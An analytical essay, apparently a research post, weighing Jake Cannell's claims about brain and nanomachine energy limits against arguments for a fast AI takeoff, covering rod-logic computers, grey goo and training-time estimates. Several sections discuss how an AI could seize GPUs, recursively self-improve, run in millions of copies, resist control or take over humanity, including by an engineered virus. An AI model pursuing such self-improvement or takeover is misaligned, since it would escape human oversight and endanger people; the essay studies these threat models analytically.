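Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised molecular manufacturing, has long argued that designed machines could far outperform cells. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler 1981) proposed starting with designed proteins and using them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. He worked out the physics in his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and in the book *Nanosystems*, which includes a design for a mechanical computer.

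*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999) describes the design. Its logic gates consist of rods about a nanometre wide that cross at right angles, with knobs along their length. The position of one rod determines whether its knob blocks the other rod or lets it slide. A blocked rod can represent 0 and a free one 1, and combinations of these crossings can carry out any logical operation.

After each operation, the rods slide back in reverse order, which undoes the computation and returns most of the energy to the springs that drive them. The gates erase nothing, so they can use less energy than the Landauer limit. Freitas gives 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate per cycle, or 0.003 k_BT. The registers, which store results, erase bits, and each reset releases about k_BT ln 2. In a 1989 message, *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules*, Ralph Merkle had estimated that rod logic uses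 about 10^-21 joules per operation, nearly 80 times Freitas's figure.

Drexler's example computer has a million gates and ten thousand registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide, and runs at a billion cycles a second. The gates would use 10^6 × 10^9 × 1.3 × 10^-23 joules a second, or 13 nanowatts. If every register erased one bit per cycle, the registers would use another 30 nanowatts. Freitas gives a total of 60 nanowatts for about a billion operations a second, or 6 × 10^-17 joules per operation. At that rate, 20 watts would power 3.3 × 10^17 operations a second, about 330 times Cannell's upper figure for the brain's synaptic operations.

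Cannell's limit doesn't apply to this estimate, because rod logic is reversible. He argues that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology is essentially robotic, so it must use energy to transform matter irreversibly. That may be true of a machine that builds things, but the computer inside it could still work reversibly.

### Friction, noise and vacuum

Drexler's estimate depends on stiff, diamond-like parts with every atom in its intended place, working in a sealed vacuum where no stray molecule can jam or slow a rod.

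Stiffness matters because heat makes every part jiggle. A part's typical displacement is √(k_BT/k), where k is the stiffness of its mounting. At 10 newtons per metre and room temperature this is 0.02 nanometres, well below the roughly 0.7 nanometres that would cause an error in Drexler's design. If the mounting were a thousand times softer, the displacement would be about 0.64 nanometres and the rods would often be in the wrong place.

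Drexler's figure for friction is more doubtful. In a discussion on LessWrong, one critic argued that it is already at the limit for a flawless block of diamond, and that sliding and colliding rods would lose about a thousand times more energy. Each gate would then use about 3 k_BT, and each operation of the whole computer about 1.3 × 10^-14 joules. The brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per synaptic operation at Cannell's upper rate, so the computer's advantage would almost vanish.

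A slower machine might recover the lost efficiency, because slower movement wastes less energy, as with erasing a bit. Running many computers in parallel would make up for the lost speed. The critic agreed that a bigger, slower version would eventually work but doubted that it could compete with transistors. Freitas himself expects mechanical computers to be slower than electronic ones, since a push travels along a rod at the speed of sound.

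Heat is another reason to slow down. The example computer gives off about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, so a cluster of them using 20 watts would be a quarter of a millimetre across. Freitas describes cooling by fluid flowing through branching channels at close to the speed of sound. A practical machine would probably spread its computers out or run them more slowly.

Experiments are a long way from testing any of this. In 1990, engineers at the University of Minnesota made sliding mechanical gates about 30 micrometres across. In 1996, a group at IBM in Zurich pushed single ball-shaped carbon molecules along a copper surface like beads on an abacus, and other researchers operated a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres in size. These devices show that small mechanical parts can hold and change a state, but none of the tests Freitas describes measured losses near 0.003 k_BT. Researchers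 have since simulated other molecular gates, but simulations can't establish how much friction a real gate would have. We would learn more from cycling a single pair of crossed rods millions of times and measuring the heat loss than from further calculations.

### Would nanomachines run into biology's constraints?

In the LessWrong post *grey goo is unlikely*, bhauth argues that self-replicating nanomachines would face much the same constraints as cells. "Grey goo" refers to a feared scenario in which replicators consume everything around them. bhauth quotes the chemist Richard Smalley, who argued that controlling a reaction atom by atom requires a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms around it, "something very much like an enzyme". If so, a nanomachine would need enzymes or close equivalents, and would begin to resemble a cell.

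Drexler's defenders reply that Smalley refuted a method Drexler had never proposed. Yudkowsky adds that proteins hold their shape mostly through weak forces between atoms, which he compares to static cling, while a diamond-like machine would have strong covalent bonds throughout. This is a good argument that such a machine would be stronger, but it doesn't show how to assemble one, which was Smalley's question.

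bhauth also doubted that mechanical computers could control a nanomachine's arm. A number that sets the arm's position has to produce large movements as well as small ones, and the long levers this requires would push too weakly. One reader answered that in rod logic each rod stands for a single bit, and a small force that moves one rod can later block a much larger force on another. bhauth replied that the arm would still need several such amplifiers, which would use a lot of energy, and that thermal noise would throw off its position.

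Other replies used living things as examples, such as bacteria, which are self-replicating molecular machines that have already covered the planet. *grey goo requires ai* makes a similar comparison with people, who multiply and spread. But these examples show only that replicators as good as life can exist, which nobody disputes. A better reply was that a designer has options that a cell lacks. For example, a cell has limited room in its genome for instructions about where to send each protein, while a designed machine could have a separate channel for each protein.

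Some of the constraints also disappear if the machines don't have to replicate. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that Drexler came to believe large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. A machine built in a factory doesn't have to carry the means to copy itself, and a technician or another machine can replace it when it wears out.

### What an energy limit leaves open

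Even if Cannell is right that no machine could assemble molecules with much less energy than a cell, a machine could still assemble them faster, given more power, or build with stronger materials. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet flies faster and carries passengers. Another noted that nuclear bombs are dangerous even though they release far less energy per kilogram than antimatter would. Cannell accepts that an AI could kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, which would not require anything more energy-efficient than a cell.

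His limit matters most for machines that live outdoors on sunlight, as algae do, because they can't draw more power. But their energy budget depends on how much sunlight they capture as well as how efficiently they copy themselves. Plants typically store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. A replicator that could grow its own panels might have perhaps twenty times as much energy to build with as a plant of the same area, even if it assembled each molecule no more efficiently. However, no engineer knows how to grow a working panel from air, water and soil.

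## What follows for superintelligence and the speed of AI takeoff?

Cannell uses his claims about neurons, chips and nanomachines to argue that "foom" is possible but unlikely. The term is forum slang for a takeoff in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation in days or hours. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, from April 2023, gives the fullest version of his argument and adds an account of where an AI's improvement could come from to his earlier points about efficient neurons.

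1. To foom, an AI near human level would have to improve by many orders of magnitude.
2. The improvement must come from more hardware, better hardware or better software.
3. An AI can't get enough extra hardware in days, because the chips don't exist.
4. Better hardware offers little, because brains, chips and cells are all close to practical limits.
5. Better software offers little either, because neural networks work about as well as anything will.
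6. Takeoff will therefore be slow.

He also gives a formula. If C is an AI's capability, then roughly

C = min(s × e × J, s × m × D).

Here s is capability per operation (the quality of the software), e is operations per joule, J is the energy available, m is operations per dollar, and D is the money available. Energy or money, whichever runs out first, sets the limit. The evidence about spikes and synapses directly concerns only e, and most of the objections to Cannell concern the other four terms.

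In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he calls it obvious that AIs will become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on much more power. He estimates that GPT-4 absorbed more than 100 human lifetimes of text in about three months, roughly 10,000 times faster than a person could. If AI ends humanity, he expects it to happen through slow economic competition.

He also treats the brain's efficiency as a reason to expect human-level AI soon. If the brain's 20 watts can't support much more computing than a GPU already does, AI doesn't need much better hardware to match it. In 2023 he predicted that human-level AI would take about as much training as GPT-4.

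### How quickly could an AI retrain itself?

Cannell assumes that an AI improves itself by designing a better successor and training it, so training time limits the speed of takeoff. He estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 operations in its first 32 years. Allowing for the slow memory of GPUs, he estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 operations. He counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs in the world in 2023, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and assumed that each new level would take ten times as much training as the last. The table shows how long each level would take if an AI controlled a million such GPUs.

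| Training run | Human level takes 10^24 operations | Human level takes 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| First level above human | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Second level | 28 hours | 4 months |
| Third level | 12 days | 3 years |

Cannell says that in the easier case an AI might gain three levels in a week. But by his own figures, it would gain the first two in about 31 hours and the third on the thirteenth day.

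He thought even this was unlikely. The AI would need to control nearly all the world's GPUs, but only about a tenth were available to rent, and renting every one would have cost more than $1 million an hour. It would also have to train across scattered data centres almost as efficiently as in one building. Otherwise each round would take 10 to 100 times as long.

The GPU count is the most outdated part of Cannell's argument. At peak, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site would perform 1.6 × 10^20 16-bit operations a second, a sixth of his estimate for the entire world. A one-gigawatt site of the same design would exceed his world total by 60%, and companies have since begun building on that scale. An AI running at such a site would not have to rent scattered machines or hack into them. Cannell did expect hardware growth to change his estimates. He added that each year without a foom also makes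 one harder, because people gain better AI to defend themselves with.

His estimate of the training needed has shifted the other way. He put GPT-4 at about 10^25 operations, while Epoch AI estimated that xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. People still disagree about whether any AI matches humans on all tasks. If reaching human level takes 10^27 operations and the next level takes ten times that, the gigawatt site would need at least ten weeks for one round of training. That supports Cannell's case against a takeoff in days, but it doesn't depend on how efficient neurons are.

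### A brain the size of a factory

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory. Human brains use only a small part of humanity's energy, so an AI could run on far more than a brain's 20 watts without being any more efficient.

Cannell answered that a typical power plant produces about a gigawatt, enough to run roughly a million GPUs. At NVIDIA's 2023 rate of production, making that many of its best chips would have taken more than ten years, and the data centre would have cost over $100 billion. He expected the data centre to produce something like a GPT-5, and he did not believe that even 100,000 copies of such a model could easily overpower humanity. Habryka replied that this made the supply of GPUs the bottleneck and energy efficiency irrelevant. Cannell conceded that energy is not an especially tight constraint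 on early human-level AI, but maintained that it is one on superintelligence.

Another reader made a better argument for his view. Under the scaling laws AI companies used at the time, a model with 10,000 times as many connections also needs 10,000 times as much training data, and so 10^8 times as much computation. If training a human-level model took 10^28 operations, training a single model 10,000 times larger would take 10^36, or about 20 million years at the gigawatt site. This is a strong argument against one giant mind trained by the methods of 2023. It doesn't apply to many human-sized minds, because copying a trained model requires no further training.

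### The electricity bill

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes wrote that if an AI matched a person while using 1,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost well below his local minimum wage. The brain uses about 20 watts, so the AI would use about 20 kilowatts. At the 2025 average price for American businesses, about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $2.60 an hour. The electricity would cost less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour at any price up to 36 cents per kilowatt-hour.

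The chips would cost more than the power. Twenty kilowatts can run about 28 H100s, which cost $19 an hour at $30,000 each, spread over five years of constant use. At that rate, replacing a lawyer with the machine would save money, but replacing a cleaner would not. The machine's cost would depend mostly on operations per dollar, the m in Cannell's formula, and only slightly on operations per joule.

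Cannell largely agreed with Byrnes about early AI. He pointed out that robots have to carry their own power supply, so efficiency matters much more for them. He also calculated that the world's entire power production, which he put at just under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. Byrnes noted that Hitler and Stalin each had only one brain, so he thought a few thousand AIs might be enough for a takeover.

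Byrnes also predicted that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to run them. This now looks doubtful in one sense. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. Epoch AI had forecast in 2024 that power supply would limit the largest training runs of 2030 slightly more than chip manufacturing would. But the shortage is of power stations, grid connections and finished buildings in the right places, and electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Either more efficient chips or more gas turbines would ease the shortage.

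### Running faster

Yudkowsky returned to the brain's limits in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares. The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, concentrates on speed and doesn't use the half-million figure. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about 100 times. Even if reproducing the effect of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine running at a billion operations a second could think 10^9 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000 times faster than a person.

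This argument would hold even if the brain were at the limit. At the brain's own efficiency, a mind running 10,000 times faster would draw 200 kilowatts. Each hour, it would use $26 of electricity and do more than a year of human thinking. Cannell accepts that power can be traded for speed in this way. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* argued more generally that efficiency is a ratio, and that the value of AI may lie in changing the denominator, for instance from thought per joule to thought per hour.

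The supplement also applies the calculation to existing hardware, but the claim is weaker there because it counts how fast transistors switch and leaves out how fast data can reach them. A brain-sized network with 10^15 bits of weights that reads all of them 100 times a second moves 10^17 bits a second. At 5 picojoules a bit, fetching them from ordinary memory chips takes 500 kilowatts. Running just one such network 10,000 times faster would take 5 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. A new design that kept the weights beside the arithmetic circuits or skipped the inactive ones would need much less power.

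### Does takeoff need only one open route?

One commenter in the prize thread accepted nearly all of Cannell's background claims about physics but still found them "not-at-all sufficient" to show that AI won't foom. Other critics argued that an AI might improve through software, new chips, more chips, faster operation or sheer numbers, and that a takeoff needs only one of these to work.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that three independent routes each have a 20% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If Cannell's argument rules out one route completely, the chance falls to 36%.

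Cannell replied that he was answering a particular story, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, runs out of software improvements, and then builds nanotechnology to continue. Each stage depends on the one before, so he only has to show that one of them fails. He is right about that story, but *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also says that without an inefficient brain and inefficient software there is "little to no room for recursive self improvement", which is a claim about every route to self-improvement.

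The case for a gradual takeoff doesn't depend on Cannell's physics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the book's claim that engineers will have to get AI right on the first try. They argue that most technologies develop in small steps, and that AIs will go through a long middle stage when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage.

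Erdil and Besiroglu also co-wrote the estimate that chips could become about 200 times more efficient. They evidently see no conflict between such a large possible improvement and gradual progress. The two are compatible because the size of the possible improvement doesn't determine how fast anyone can achieve it.

### Software has no thermodynamic limit of its own

Habryka pointed out that an AI can't change the thermodynamic efficiency of the chips it runs on by rewriting its code. If the first stage of a fast takeoff happens in software, the Landauer limit doesn't constrain it. Cannell accepts that software needs a separate argument and offers several.

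Cannell expects AI software to stay close to the limits of its hardware, as video games have. Programmers learned to get nearly everything out of each new console within a few years, and no genius will ever make a modern game run on a 1970s Atari. He also argues that evolution produced many circuits for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly converged on similar ones, which researchers have since rediscovered. A design thousands of times better would have to be one that neither evolution nor researchers have found.

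Cannell's readers replied that Einstein's brain used about as much energy as anyone else's, so better "software" alone seems to make a large difference. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates the gap between top scientists and their rivals. He also argued that human ability appears to level off, since about 100 billion people have lived and none seems to have been ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. But that plateau may apply only to brains of one size that learn for one lifetime, in which case it would not limit machines. Another reader objected that Cannell's argument would also have ruled out humans pulling so far ahead of chimpanzees. Cannell attributes that lead to language, which let people build on each other's knowledge, and says this can happen only once. But AIs, unlike people, can copy a trained mind exactly.

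Measurements of AI progress support Cannell only in part. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given standard in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, a tenfold saving every 27 months. This progress is smooth, as he predicted, but the field doesn't seem to exhaust each generation of hardware quickly. The measurements can't show how much further the savings will go, or how fast they would come if AIs did most of the research.

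The brain's efficiency may even count against Cannell's argument here, because the more efficiently the brain learns, the more room AI software has to improve. At Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years, 500 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. If AI software could learn as much from each operation as a child does, companies could train far better models on the chips they already own. Cannell could answer that a language model uses the extra training to learn far more facts than any person knows. That is true, but it probably doesn't explain the whole factor of 500.

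Estimates of how much room for improvement remains vary widely. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggested in 2025 that chip technology could improve by about 6 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits, and software by 6 to 16. The chip estimate includes designs beyond the conventional ones Cannell had in mind. The software estimate is little more than informed guesswork, as its wide range suggests, but even its low end is far above Cannell's own estimate. He has said that he found potential for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude, and that reaching powerful AI at all would use up much of it.

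Some of Cannell's readers expected something between the two positions. One predicted that AIs and people would work together on each new generation and achieve about a hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months, before progress had to wait for new hardware. Cannell wrote that much of a similar scenario sounded like something he would write. A hundredfold improvement in a year is slow by Yudkowsky's standards, but most governments would struggle to respond to it in time.

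### At the limit, or a million times short of it

Even if no conventional machine could use less energy per operation than the brain, machines could still think faster by using more power, run in millions of copies and improve their software. The limit would only lower the number of operations they could perform with a given amount of energy. The table applies Cannell's figure of 5 terawatts to three kinds of machine, each doing the work of one brain.

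| Efficiency of the machine | Power per mind | Minds that 5 terawatts could run |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of the brain's | 20 kilowatts | 250 million |
| Equal to the brain's | 20 watts | 250 billion |
| A million times the brain's | 20 microwatts | 2.5 × 10^17 |

Even if artificial minds were only as efficient as the brain, the world's power could run about thirty of them for every living person. One reader was reassured by the idea that limited energy would stop an AI's growth at roughly the scale of human civilisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that people would have lost control long before an AI reached that scale.

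If the brain falls a million times short of the physical limits, the gap would matter a great deal in the long run, but an AI could not exploit it until someone had designed and manufactured new hardware. Chip efficiency has lately improved by about 40% a year. At that rate a millionfold improvement takes 41 years, twice Cannell's estimate of two decades. If AIs sped up the work tenfold, it would take about four years. The gap could lead to a foom only if computers could be built in days, perhaps with the nanotechnology Yudkowsky expects, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

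The answer would therefore change forecasts for the years after AI reaches human level much more than forecasts for the first days or months. It would also change how much weight to give the nanotechnology scenario.

Cannell said nearly the same thing late in his exchange with Habryka. He wrote that once both sides agree that an AI has no easy way to build vastly more efficient computers, the main crux for a fast takeoff seems to be how much room software has to improve.
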